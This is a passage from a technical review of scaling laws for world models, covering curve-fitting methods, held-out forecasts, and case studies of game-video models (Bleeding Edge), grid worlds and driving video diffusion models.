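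The team could have noticed the problem from the residuals, the differences between measured and fitted losses. With more runs, the measured losses would lie below the line in the middle of the range and above it at both ends. This pattern means the curve has the wrong shape, even if every residual is small.

Leaving out the floor is a common mistake. Many of the papers that Li and colleagues reviewed took logarithms and fitted a straight line, which omits the floor and gives errors at small values too much weight. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting the floor can easily make an exponent less than half its true value. Anyone judging a scaling law should also look for a comparison with other kinds of curve. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with exponential curves, and for the amount of data, the power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times lower.

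*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared five curves by fitting them to results from smaller training sets and predicting results on larger ones. For the losses of five language models, a pure power law was off by 0.6% to 1.7%, and a power law with a floor was off by 0.03% to 0.17%.

Their own proposal is a curve that bends. With one bend, or break, it is

L = E + b·C^(−c₀) · [1 + (C/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁·f)

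Far below C = d, the bracketed factor is close to 1, so the excess loss falls with exponent c₀. Far above d, the factor behaves like (C/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the formula by another such factor and adds three constants.

The broken curve gave the best predictions on 69% of the image classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, but most of these tasks measured error rates on tests. On the losses of the five language models, it beat the power law with a floor four times, by less than 0.1 percentage points each time. A power law with a floor is therefore a reasonable default for a world model's prediction loss, while success rates may well need a curve that bends. Losses can need one too, as in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, which fits the loss of language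 models with two power-law terms in compute and a floor.

A curve with one break has six constants, so a good fit to six or fewer runs means nothing. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so only its predictions count as evidence.

A fit can't predict a break from runs that stop well short of it, so a straight line through small runs doesn't rule out a bend beyond them. When Caballero and colleagues trained models to add four-digit numbers, the curve broke at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included some training sets of at least 720 examples, even though each point was the average of more than 1,000 runs.

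*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. The extended formula can also describe a loss that rises again, for example because the learning rate is too high. A break that involves three inputs adds five constants.

This unified formula predicted best on 61% of the image tasks and 89% of the language tasks. Three simpler versions can in principle fit the same range of shapes but usually predicted worse, so the advantage came from rules built into the formula, not from greater flexibility. One such rule is that performance depends only on the amount of data when everything else is plentiful. The formula still needs fitted points close to every break.

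### 4. A larger run predicted in advance

A close fit to the runs used for fitting is weak evidence that a scaling law will extrapolate. On the grid of runs that Videau and colleagues trained, the Chinchilla equation had an average error of 0.8% inside the fitted range and more than six times that on the three largest runs. They recommend testing four cases separately: runs inside the fitted range, runs with larger models, runs with more data, and runs with both.

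The larger run must also not be used to choose the curve. If a team tries five formulas and keeps the one that best predicts its largest run, that run has become part of the fit. Caballero and colleagues (2026) avoid this by dividing the small runs into a training set and a validation set, so that no training run is larger than a validation run in every input. They choose the number of breaks that best predicts the validation set, refit the curve to all the small runs, and only then compare it with the larger runs.

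A prediction published before the run is better still, because nobody can adjust it afterwards. According to the website Backlist, the Marin team did this for a language model trained with 10²³ FLOPs, and the model reached a lower loss than predicted. A lower loss than predicted is still an error in the scaling law's prediction, and should be judged by its size.

The usual way to report the gap, as a percentage of the whole loss, can be misleading, because even a useless forecast comes within a few percent when the floor makes up most of the loss. In the made-up example, the pure power law misses the loss at C = 10,000 by 18%. A forecast that the loss would stay at 0.225, which requires no knowledge of scaling, misses by only 9%.

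A better measure divides the error by the improvement that the law predicted:

|measured loss − predicted loss| / (loss of the largest fitted run − predicted loss)

The result is 0 if the forecast was perfect and 1 if the loss did not fall at all. In the example, the law predicted that the loss would fall by 0.056 from C = 100 to C = 10,000, but it fell by 0.019. The error is 0.037, or two thirds of the predicted improvement.

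In the driving study by Besnier and colleagues, the fitted equation missed the loss of the 447-million-parameter model by 0.7%. This is a good match, though by the same calculation the error is about 7% of the predicted improvement over the 135-million-parameter model.

A study fails this test if it has no held-out larger run, or if its prediction error is close to the size of the predicted improvement. A run only slightly larger than the fitted ones is weak evidence either way.

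### 5. Uncertainty in the floor and the exponent

Suppose the team in the example now adds a floor to its curve. Three runs determine three constants exactly, so with perfect measurements the team recovers the true law. But if the loss at C = 10 is wrong by just 1%, it gets a different law:

| Measured loss at C = 10 | Floor | Exponent | Predicted loss at C = 10,000 | Predicted fall from C = 100 |
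|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% too low | 0.208 | 0.37 | 0.211 | 0.014 |
| Exact | 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.206 | 0.019 |
| 1% too high | 0.187 | 0.24 | 0.200 | 0.025 |

Each curve passes exactly through its three points, so the quality of the fit doesn't show whether the prediction is reliable. The predicted improvement nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

More training runs make a fitted scaling law more reliable, but often not reliable enough. *Ambiguous Fits* describes an algorithm that searches for every curve that fits almost as well as the best one. On artificial data, two curves had fitting errors within 1% of the minimum. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, they differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

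On four real sets of language-model runs, the researchers looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method returned. These curves differed by factors of 14 to 146, partly because the standard method had not found the best fit. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

The fitted constants can also depend on where the search starts. Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla runs, starting from the published constants, and got almost the same constants back. A search from thousands of other starting points found a better fit.

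A study should therefore give a range for the floor, the exponent and the forecast. The simplest method is to refit the law many times on random selections of the runs. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a statistical model to predict the learning curves of model sizes that nobody has trained. It simulates these curves repeatedly and fits a law each time, which shows how much the constants vary. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most methods give only a single estimate, and proposes a network that produces a range.

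These ranges can still be too narrow because each point usually comes from a single run, and a different random initialization or data order would have given a slightly different loss. World-model teams could measure this variation with little compute by training their smallest models several times.

An exponent without a range fails the test. An extremely narrow range is also suspicious, as the 2022 Chinchilla paper showed.

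### 6. New environments and encoders

A law fitted to one game or one city may describe only that game or city. A team can check this by holding out whole environments, such as a game level or a building, and plotting the loss on them against compute. Random frames held out from the training recordings are too easy a test, because the model has trained on neighbouring frames that are almost identical. If the loss keeps falling on familiar scenes but levels off in new ones, the law does not hold for the situations where people want to use the model.

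The team should also repeat at least part of the study with another tokenizer or encoder. The constants will change, but a power law should still fit. If the exponent also changes substantially, forecasters will need a separate series of runs for each new tokenizer or encoder.

To compare encoders in latent world models, researchers need a common measure outside the encoders' features, such as the error in an object's predicted position. Loss alone is not enough, because an encoder that produced the same features for every image would give a loss of zero but be useless.

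Evidence from language models suggests that scaling laws often fail on models unlike those used to fit them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tested broken scaling laws and other curves that predict accuracy on language tasks. Their errors grew as the model's design and training became less like those used for the fit. The paper proposes a neural network to replace these curves, so the comparison may be biased, and accuracy is harder to predict than loss. Still, a world-model team can't assume that its law will hold after a change of design.

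### 7. Better rollouts and plans

The loss usually measures a single prediction from real observations, but a planner needs a rollout of many steps. A study should therefore test the same series of models on longer rollouts and planning tasks, and plot those results against the loss. If the loss falls but rollouts still go wrong after the same number of steps, or the planning success rate stays flat, the law does not predict how useful the models are.

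Even for language models, loss only loosely predicts success on a task. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examines five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests and finds that each step in turning a model's probabilities into a score weakens the relationship with scale. To answer correctly, a model must give the right option a higher probability than the few wrong options listed. Scaling may raise the right option's probability, but the model still fails if a wrong option's probability rises above it.

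A similar problem arises in planning. A planner compares the predicted outcomes of several actions, so the model must rank those outcomes correctly. A lower average error does not guarantee this, because much of the improvement might be in the background of the image, which is the same whichever action the robot takes.

Success rates are also noisy. With 100 trials per model, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a seven-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance. A convincing study needs several model sizes and hundreds of trials for each, which is much easier in simulation than on a real robot.

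## Video games: models that predict image tokens

In 2024, Pearce and colleagues at Microsoft Research published the first scaling laws for world models. They stayed as close as they could to the method used for language models, training a transformer with a cross-entropy loss to predict tokens one after another, so their study is the most direct test of whether the language results carry over. The loss followed a power law, as it does for language models, but the best way to divide compute between model size and data depended on the tokenizer and on what the model had to predict.

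### The recordings and the models

The recordings come from *Bleeding Edge*, a fast game in which two teams of four fight over parts of a map. With help from the game's developer, Ninja Theory, the researchers collected 8.6 years of human play from about 61,000 matches on seven maps. Each recording pairs what the player saw with the controller inputs. Human play suits a scaling study because it is varied. If a simple program had played instead, even small models might soon learn everything in the data, and larger ones would show no benefit.

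The team trained two tokenizers, then froze them and trained separate world models on the output of each:

| | Smaller tokenizer | Larger tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per image | 256 | 540 |
| Image size in pixels | 128 × 128 | 300 × 180 |
| Tokenizer design | convolutional network, 28 million parameters | vision transformer, 150 million parameters |
| Recordings for the world models | one map, 1.1 years | seven maps, 8.6 years |
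| World models in the fit | 15 to 206 million parameters | 4 to 206 million parameters |

With fewer than 256 tokens, the reconstructed images lost too much of the gameplay. Even with 256, they lost details such as an enemy's health bar, so the team also built the larger tokenizer.

The controller inputs add 16 tokens to each frame. The world model is a transformer built like GPT-2. It takes ten frames, or one second of play, as input and learns to predict the image tokens.

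The analysis assumes that models train on fresh data, so that the training loss can stand in for the test loss. But Pearce and colleagues allowed up to four passes over the recordings, because earlier work on language models had found that four passes do almost no harm. Nobody has established that the same limit holds for game video.

### How the tokenizer changes the best split

The team estimated the best split with two of the methods from the Chinchilla paper, the compute-optimal frontier and the additive loss equation. Pearce and colleagues prefer the frontier method because it assumes less about the shape of the training curves. The exponents below show how fast the best model size grows with compute:

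| Predicted output | Input per image | From the frontier | From the loss equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image (world model) | 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Next image (world model) | 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Player's action (behaviour cloning) | 540 tokens | no estimate | 0.32 |
| Player's action (behaviour cloning) | one embedding | 0.66 | 0.47 |

With 256 tokens per image, model size and data should grow about equally, as in the corrected results for language. With 540 tokens per image, if compute increases tenfold, the model should be 4.2 times as large and train on only 2.3 times as many tokens.

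Pearce and colleagues' largest model had been trained on about 330 tokens per parameter at the point they judged close to optimal for it. Chinchilla's ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, so the equal growth at 256 tokens doesn't mean that the ratio is the same.

When more tokens describe the same picture, each covers a smaller part of it and is easier to predict from its neighbours, which takes a smaller model and fewer examples. This is a reason to expect the tokenizer to change the split between model size and data. But as Pearce and colleagues acknowledge, the argument doesn't show which requirement shrinks more, so it can't predict the direction of the change. The case for the tokenizer effect therefore rests on experiments.

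The game results alone are not enough, because the two tokenizers also differed in design, image size and maps. It also isn't clear which one compresses more, because the larger tokenizer uses more tokens per image, but each token covers 100 pixels, compared with 64 for the smaller one.

A cleaner comparison uses RT-1, a dataset of 14 days of people operating a robot arm for tasks such as picking a banana out of a bowl. Pearce and colleagues shrank every image to 128 × 128 pixels and trained five tokenizers of the same design, with 16, 36, 64, 100 and 256 tokens per image. For each tokenizer, they trained world models of five sizes and repeated the series three times. The exponent for model size rose with the number of tokens per image. No model had more than a million parameters, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact exponents.

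The same thing happened with text. On a collection of books, the exponent was 0.66 with one token per character and 0.44 with GPT-2's tokenizer, which packs several characters into each token. The equal split for language models therefore depends partly on their tokenizers. Henighan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the tokenizer made no difference to the split for images and video, but they used the older methods that had also given the wrong split for language.

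### Copying the player instead of predicting the screen

Pearce and colleagues also trained the 540-token transformer for behaviour cloning on the same recordings. The exponent for model size fell to 0.32, so most additional compute should go into more data. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best policy had 11 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the best world model.

The low exponent has two likely causes. First, the training signal is sparse. Of the 556 tokens for each frame, the world model learns from 540 and the policy only from the 16 (3%) that encode the action. Second, actions are coarse targets. An image token represents something quite specific, such as a colour and texture that may occur on only one map, whereas the same recorded action can serve different purposes. A player who runs straight ahead could be escaping, chasing someone or heading for a checkpoint.

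The team tested this explanation by training small models to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. The exponent was 0.63 when every character counted towards the loss. It fell to 0.15 when only the last of 16 characters counted and the model only had to predict which of two random groups that character belonged to. Sparse and coarse targets can therefore greatly lower the exponent, but this experiment can't show that they account for the whole difference in the game, because the team chose how sparse and coarse to make the toy task.

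The exponent of 0.32 is uncertain. Policies with more than 2 million parameters were still improving when training ended, so the frontier method did not work and the estimate depends on the loss equation. The best sizes given in the paper also grow faster than this exponent implies. They rise from 2 million parameters at 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 11 million at 10¹⁹, a factor of 5.5 rather than 2.1. Neither factor is precise, because only four sizes were tried.

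In another version of the policy, a small convolutional network condenses each image into a single embedding, a list of numbers that the transformer reads as one input. The exponent then rises to 0.66. Pearce and colleagues attribute this to the computation behind each action. A transformer with a million parameters performs about a billion operations per action if it reads 556 tokens, but only 2 million if it reads one embedding. The token version can therefore learn a much more complicated policy with the same number of parameters, and needs far more data to reach its limit.

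The contrast between 0.32 and 0.66 is exaggerated because the two numbers come from different methods. Using the loss equation for both gives 0.32 and 0.47. A single embedding still raises the exponent, but the best split between model size and data is then close to equal rather than tilted towards larger models.

Later studies of game-playing policies have also fitted scaling laws. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained policies on many 3D games. They found that as the amount of data grew, the loss of their largest model fell towards a floor as a power law with an exponent of 0.23. Ten times as many recordings would remove about 42% of the loss above that floor.

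*Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) fitted the loss equation to policies for the fighting game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. Its transformer reads one token per frame, built from game data such as positions and damage. The exponent for model size was 0.63, close to the 0.66 for *Bleeding Edge*, but the smallest model tested was best at every budget, so the estimated optima lie outside the tested range.

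Janati and colleagues then used their equation to forecast the loss of two final models, with 10 and 75 million parameters. Both forecasts were too low by nearly 0.04 nats, which is about 32% of the predicted excess loss for the smaller model and 42% for the larger one. But the forecast difference between their losses was 0.031 nats, close to the measured 0.032. The final runs used a different mix of recordings and stopped at a different stage of the learning-rate schedule, which may have raised both losses by about the same amount. A scaling law can evidently be useful for choosing between model sizes even when its loss forecasts are wrong. These results are not evidence about world models, because the policies predict only actions.

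### The 894-million-parameter run

To test whether their fit extrapolates, Pearce and colleagues trained an 894-million-parameter world model on the 256-token images, using about ten times as much compute as any run in the fit. They report very good agreement with the model size and amount of data that the fit predicted.

However, they chose the point of comparison after the run. They found the point on the training curve where the measured loss came closest to the extrapolated loss, at about 1.58 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and compared the model's size and data with the predictions for that budget. This procedure selects the point where the loss forecast looks most accurate. A stricter test would have fixed the compute budget beforehand and reported the error in the loss there.

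The agreement on model size and data is a single result. Since C = 6ND and the model size was fixed, choosing C also fixed D, so if the model size matched its prediction, the amount of data had to match too. The match is also a fairly weak test, because with an exponent of 0.49, doubling the compute would have raised the predicted model size by only 40%. And because the team trained only one size at this scale, the run can't show that 894 million parameters was the best choice. That would have required training a smaller and a larger model with the same compute.

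The measured loss was somewhat higher than forecast. Pearce and colleagues think better settings would have lowered it, but they could not tune a run of this size extensively. Repeated data may also have raised the loss. By the chosen point, the model had processed about 295 billion tokens, and the recordings from the single map contain only 97 billion, so it had seen them at least three times.

The loss in this run kept falling roughly as expected over another tenfold increase in compute. This is stronger evidence than most studies of world models provide, but much weaker than OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4.

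### Loss, video quality and reward

A forecast of the loss is useful only if a lower loss means a better world model. Pearce and colleagues took checkpoints from their 256-token models and generated 1,024 ten-second videos with each, starting from a real frame and following a real player's inputs. They compared the videos with the recordings using two standard scores. LPIPS uses a trained network to measure how different two images look, and FVD compares the statistics of two sets of videos. Both scores improved as the loss fell, with correlations of 0.77 for LPIPS and 0.83 for FVD.

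The scores measure long rollouts of ten seconds, or 100 frames, while the loss measures the prediction of one token at a time. The correlation between them is therefore more informative than a correlation between the loss and another one-step measure would be. But the comparison includes checkpoints from different stages of training. Barely trained models have a high loss and make bad video, and a few of them can produce a strong correlation even if the loss poorly predicts which of two well-trained models is better.

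Neither score isolates the effect of the player's actions, which matters most for planning. In *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) trained world models of the car-football game *Rocket League*. In run after run, the pictures became plausible early, and most of the remaining training went into refining the predicted effects of each action. A score for appearance could therefore level off while the model is still learning the effects of actions.

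Pearce and colleagues also cite much stronger correlations, beyond −0.94, between loss and the reward that an agent earns in Atari games and the dungeon game *NetHack*. These come from their reanalysis of a 2023 imitation learning study by Tuyls and colleagues, in which models copied a highly skilled program. The link is close because a policy with a lower loss picks the program's action more often and can play the game directly. A world model doesn't pick actions, so the reward also depends on the planner that uses it. The *Bleeding Edge* study includes no agents that plan with its world models, so these correlations can't be carried over to them.

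### A later law from grid worlds

*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to world models of two simple simulated worlds. An agent moves around a grid in which hidden rules change what its commands do. For example, "up" may move it to the right, or a wind may push it south. The model infers the rules from up to 256 examples of actions and their results, then predicts the outcome of a new action. Unlike the *Bleeding Edge* models, these are latent world models. The largest one in the fit had only 790,000 parameters.

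Yan and colleagues report that training loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.072) in MechanismGrid, where the agent only has to find its way, and as C^(−0.154) in KeyDoor, where it also needs a key. The best model size grew as C^0.39 and C^0.43, respectively. Both loss fits are power laws without a floor, and the published losses suggest that this is the wrong shape. In MechanismGrid, the measured loss lies above the fitted line at the two smallest and three largest budgets and below it at all nine in between, as expected if the fit is missing a floor. At the largest budget, the loss is about 10% above the line. The KeyDoor losses deviate differently, falling by 11% over the first tenfold increase in compute and by 40% over the next. Neither exponent is a safe basis for extrapolation, even though the average errors are only about 4%.

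MechanismGrid also shows that a falling training loss can mislead. At high budgets, prediction error on new combinations of familiar rules rose while training loss kept falling overall. The 256 examples' benefit to navigation peaked at 46 percentage points and then shrank to 27. It shrank even when the planner received exact distances to the goal, so the planner's scoring of outcomes can't be the only cause.

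### The seven tests

| Test | *Bleeding Edge* | Grid worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Named loss, wide range | Cross-entropy; best models span roughly a 200- to 600-fold range of compute | Prediction error mixed with other training terms; 5,000-fold and 800-fold |
| Tuning at every size | Learning rate tuned size by size, except for the largest run | One learning rate for all sizes |
| Rival curves | Floor included, no other curve tried | No floor, visible misfit |
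| Larger run predicted | Partly; comparison point chosen afterwards | Forecasts made after training, off by 7% to 15% on average |
| Uncertainty | No ranges for the game exponents | No ranges, one run per budget |
| New environments and encoders | Power law holds with other tokenizers and a robot dataset; no unseen maps | Error on new rule combinations rises in one world |
| Rollouts and plans | Video quality follows loss; no planning | Navigation gets worse at high budgets in one world |

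The *Bleeding Edge* study does better on most tests, but it gives no uncertainty ranges, which is a serious gap. The difference between the two fitting methods gives a rough idea of how wide the ranges might be. With 540 tokens per image and 100 times the compute, the best model should be 17 times as large according to the frontier method and 36 times as large according to the loss equation.

The compute figures are also too low, because C = 6ND omits part of the attention computation, which is substantial for inputs this long. According to the operation counts in the 2020 scaling paper, the omitted part is about 1.3 times 6ND for the smallest 540-token world model and about 0.4 times for the largest. The fit therefore underestimates compute by a larger factor for small models than for large ones, and repeating the runs would not reveal this error.

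The team also split the recordings by match, so the test matches took place on maps the models had trained on. The scaling law may therefore not describe how well a model predicts a map it has never seen.

A developer working with a new game or tokenizer can expect a power law but would have to measure its constants again. The RT-1 experiments suggest that an initial test need not take much compute, since models with under a million parameters were enough to show which way the best split of compute between model size and data moves.

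## Driving: video diffusion models trained on limited footage

Footage of real driving is expensive to collect and subject to privacy laws, so most laboratories have a fixed supply and train their models on the same clips several times. A scaling law for driving therefore has to account for repeated footage as well as model size and compute. Besnier and colleagues published the most detailed such law in August 2026. The loss of their video diffusion models followed a power law up to 1.1 billion parameters, but a model eight times larger achieved only about 63% of the improvement the law predicted.

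### GAIA-1, VaViM and text-to-video models

In *GAIA-1* (2023), a year before the *Bleeding Edge* study, Hu, Russell and colleagues at Wayve, a self-driving software company, fitted a power law to a driving world model but did not publish the fitted constants. The model is a transformer with 6.5 billion parameters that predicts 576 image tokens per frame from earlier frames, text, and the car's speed and steering. It was trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London.

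The Wayve team fitted a power law with a floor to models of 0.65 to 650 million parameters, each trained with less than a twentieth of the final model's compute. They report that the curve predicted the final model's cross-entropy with high accuracy, but give no figure for the error. The study has two advantages over later ones: the team measured the loss on roads the models had never seen, and 40% of the training examples included the car's actions.

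In *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), Bartoccioni, Ramzi and colleagues at the car-parts maker Valeo fitted the additive Chinchilla equation to VaViM, another image-token model, which they trained on more than 1,700 hours of driving videos from YouTube. The fit had a loss floor of 4.574 nats and exponents of 0.33 for model size and 0.28 for data. It predicted the loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model to within 0.003 nats, or 0.06%.

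The forecast's accuracy is probably partly luck. The fit used checkpoints from only two model sizes, 185 and 318 million parameters, but three constants describe the effect of size: the floor, the exponent and a multiplier. For any exponent, some floor and multiplier match both sizes equally well, so the result depends on where the fitting program starts. The paper's advice on splitting compute is also hard to reproduce. According to the paper, data should grow as N^0.96, but the published constants imply N^1.18.

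Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, were the first to fit scaling laws to video diffusion. They used models with 17 to 260 million parameters that generate general video from text. The exponents were 0.32 for model size and 0.29 for data. They tested the fit on two larger models, one of them trained with about 100 times the largest compute budget used to find the best model size. The predicted losses were off by 0.03% and 0.15%.

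When Yin and colleagues tuned the batch size and learning rate for each run, the best model size grew as C^0.41. With one fixed setting for all runs, it grew as C^0.52, which would lead a developer to build models that are too large. The main weakness for this report is that they initialized their models from an image generator. The models had therefore already learned from images before the measured training began, which may have changed the exponents.

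Driving models have since moved from tokens to diffusion. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for driving world models, describes this shift, and Wayve made the same change in *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Besnier and colleagues, also at valeo.ai, were the first to fit a scaling law to a diffusion model trained from scratch on driving video.

### What Besnier and colleagues trained

The 5,500 hours of footage come from 28 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. The team used only the front camera and cut the recordings into 2.5-second clips of 25 frames. A frozen encoder compresses each clip about 43-fold, and the diffusion model works on the compressed version.

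The training method is flow matching, the variant of diffusion in which the network predicts the difference between clip and noise. Its input is the clip's first frame and the mixture

mixture = (1 − t)·noise + t·clip

where t is a random number between 0 and 1.

Even a perfect network could not reach a loss of zero, because different clips and noise can produce the same mixture. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, show that the lowest possible loss depends on the data and on how the program mixes in noise, but not on the network. When they estimated this minimum directly and subtracted it from the losses of image models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the remaining loss followed a power law more closely. Besnier and colleagues instead estimated the minimum as part of fitting the curve, as language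 researchers usually do, so their estimates have the usual uncertainty of that method.

They trained more than 200 models in 11 sizes, from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters, with three learning rates and three batch sizes. For each size and length of training, they kept the best result.

### Three fitted laws

The team fitted the same kind of curve to model size, exposure and compute. Exposure is the number of clips a model has trained on, counting repeats.

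| Quantity | Fitted law | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Size N, in millions of parameters | 0.0595 + 0.1041·N^(−0.2125) | Every model sees 10 million clips |
| Exposure D, in tens of millions of clips | L₀ + A·D^(−0.74) | Separate fit for each size; 0.74 is the average exponent |
| Compute C, in units of 10¹² FLOPs | 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.154) | Best run at each budget |

In the exposure law, L₀ is the loss that a model of a given size would reach after unlimited training. It falls from 0.147 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. The exponent varies between 0.66 and 0.84 with no clear trend.

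Besnier and colleagues conclude that the loss improves much faster with exposure than with size. The exponent for exposure is much larger, but each exponent applies to a separate term of the loss, so the gain also depends on how large that term is. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model at 10 million clips, the exposure term is 0.005 and the size term is 0.023. Doubling the exposure removes 39% of its term and lowers the loss by 0.0019, while doubling the size removes 14% of its term and lowers the loss by 0.0032. Both roughly double the compute, so a larger model is the better use of compute at that point. Early in training, more exposure is the better use, since going from 1 to 2 million clips lowers the loss by about 0.010. This calculation is consistent with the team's compute results, in which the best model size increased with compute.

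The compute exponent of 0.154 is the same as the one for Chinchilla's loss above its floor, so in both cases ten times the compute removes about 30% of the excess loss. The match may be a coincidence, because the two losses measure different things and both floors are estimates. Still, the returns to compute in driving video are not obviously worse than in text.

### The 9-billion-parameter run

Besnier and colleagues used these laws to plan a model with 9 billion parameters. For training on 10 million clips, the size law predicted a loss of 0.0746 and the compute law predicted 0.0753, which they used as the forecast. The measured loss after 12 million clips was 0.0781, so the forecast was 3.6% too low.

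The error looks larger relative to the predicted improvement. The 1.1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 0.0828, so the law predicted a fall of 0.0075. The actual fall was 0.0047, or 63% of that, and it took 20% more clips than planned. A curve that the team later fitted to this run gives a loss of 0.0786 at 10 million clips, so the fall by then was 56% of what the law predicted. Predicting no improvement over the smaller model would have given an error of 6%.

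The team blames the learning rate, which they cut to a tenth of its original value after 3.2 million clips because training had become unstable. The scaling law did not account for this cut. Their explanation is plausible, since Yin and colleagues found video diffusion models to be sensitive to the learning rate, but the team did not test it with a second run.

The published losses offer some indirect support. If the only problem were that the floor was set too low, a power law with a higher floor should fit all the models. A curve through the results for 20 million, 1.1 billion and 9 billion parameters has a floor of about 0.0755, but it misses the 135-million-parameter model's loss by about 0.003, four times the original fit's typical error. Either the large run was poorly tuned or the curve bends somewhere above 1.1 billion parameters. Besnier and colleagues say that models with 3 or 4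 billion parameters would make the extrapolation more precise. Such models could also help show which explanation is right.

The paper also claims an "independent confirmation" of the forecast, because the curve fitted to the large run levels off at 0.0748, within 1% of the predicted 0.0753. But 0.0748 is the estimated loss after unlimited training, and the forecast was for 10 million clips. If the model needs unlimited training to reach a loss expected after less than two passes through the data, that counts against the forecast.

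### Repeating the same footage

To find out whether 5,500 hours of footage was too little, the team trained the 135-million-parameter model on smaller and smaller subsets of it, keeping the total number of clips shown to the model fixed. At 12.5 million clips, the loss was 0.0939 with all the footage and 0.0980 with only 55 hours, which the model saw about 200 times. With 5.5 hours, repeated about 2,000 times, the loss rose sharply.

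Cutting the footage a hundredfold did surprisingly little damage, but the increase of 0.0041 is almost as large as the whole gain from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. By the size law, it is equivalent to making the model about 40% smaller. Besnier and colleagues nevertheless describe repetition below about 200 passes as harmless.

Their explanation is that flow matching draws new noise each time, so the model never sees exactly the same problem twice. Evidence from text points the same way. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared ordinary language models with diffusion models that fill in randomly hidden words. They described the value of repeated data with an equation from earlier work:

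D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(P−1)/R))

U is the amount of unique data, P is the number of passes, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would be equally useful. R sets how quickly repeated data becomes less useful. R was about 15 for ordinary language models and about 500 for the diffusion models. Training for 200 passes would therefore be as useful as having 16 times as much fresh data for an ordinary model, and about 165 times as much for a diffusion model.

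These figures come from small text collections of 25 to 100 million tokens, and hiding words is different from adding noise to video. The driving study also had no image-token model trained on the same footage for comparison. Still, the results suggest that limits on repeating data that were measured on language models, such as the four passes Pearce and colleagues allowed for their game recordings, may be too strict for diffusion world models.

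The experiment shows that the supply of footage did not limit a 135-million-parameter model. It is weaker evidence about larger models, which usually overfit sooner and need more training. It also measured the average loss on ordinary driving, so it can't show whether 55 hours contain enough crashes, snow or unusual junctions. New footage could help with these rare events even if it hardly changes the average loss.

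VaViM's scaling law seems to imply the opposite, that more data would help a lot. The two results are compatible because VaViM's fit measures data by the number of clips seen in training, which doesn't separate new footage from longer training. Its clips also overlap, so each frame appears in about eight of them.

Some companies have larger collections. NATIX, which supplied the 5,500 hours, says its network of car cameras recorded over 80,000 hours in six months. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), NVIDIA trained its driving model Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours, probably selected from more than a million.

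### Loss and video quality

To check whether a lower loss meant better video, Besnier and colleagues generated 2.5-second clips from single frames of 2,000 test videos. They scored the results with Fréchet distances, the family that includes the FVD score from the *Bleeding Edge* study. Each score depends on the trained network that supplies the features. Lower is better:

| Parameters | Validation loss | Single frames | Video, I3D network | Video, VideoMAE network |
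|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.1153 | 26.9 | 176.0 | 198.4 |
| 135 million | 0.0967 | 10.7 | 68.4 | 116.9 |
| 447 million | 0.0886 | 8.7 | 48.1 | 99.4 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.0828 | 5.6 | 33.9 | 89.5 |
| 9 billion | 0.0781 | 4.9 | 37.2 | 75.9 |

The scores improve with the loss at every step except from 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, where the I3D video score worsens from 33.9 to 37.2.

The I3D score, which uses a network trained to recognize human actions, is known to measure motion poorly. Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024), in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, damaged real videos in two ways that left single frames about equally bad, but one also made the video flicker. The flicker raised the I3D score by only 4% to 36%, depending on the dataset. With one kind of damage, the score from VideoMAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos, was about five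 times as sensitive to flicker. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, traced the difference to the networks' features. Appearance accounts for more of the I3D score than flicker does, and the reverse is true for VideoMAE.

This is a reason to trust the VideoMAE score more, but it doesn't explain why the I3D score worsened, because the single-frame score improved at the same step. Chance may be part of the explanation, since the paper gives no margins of error. After further training on nuScenes, a standard set of driving scenes, the larger model had the better I3D score and a slightly worse VideoMAE score. The team attributes this to a lower learning rate during this training. A small difference between two models on one such score is evidently weak evidence that one is better.

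One encouraging example suggests that the larger model also does better on longer rollouts. In this difficult five-second case, the 1.1-billion-parameter model's video broke down after about 2.5 seconds, the length of its training clips, while the 9-billion-parameter model's video stayed coherent to the end.

### Adding control over the car

The three laws describe the models before the team added control over the car. To add it, the team trained the two largest models further with the car's path as an input. They had no recorded paths, so they used another model to estimate them from the video.

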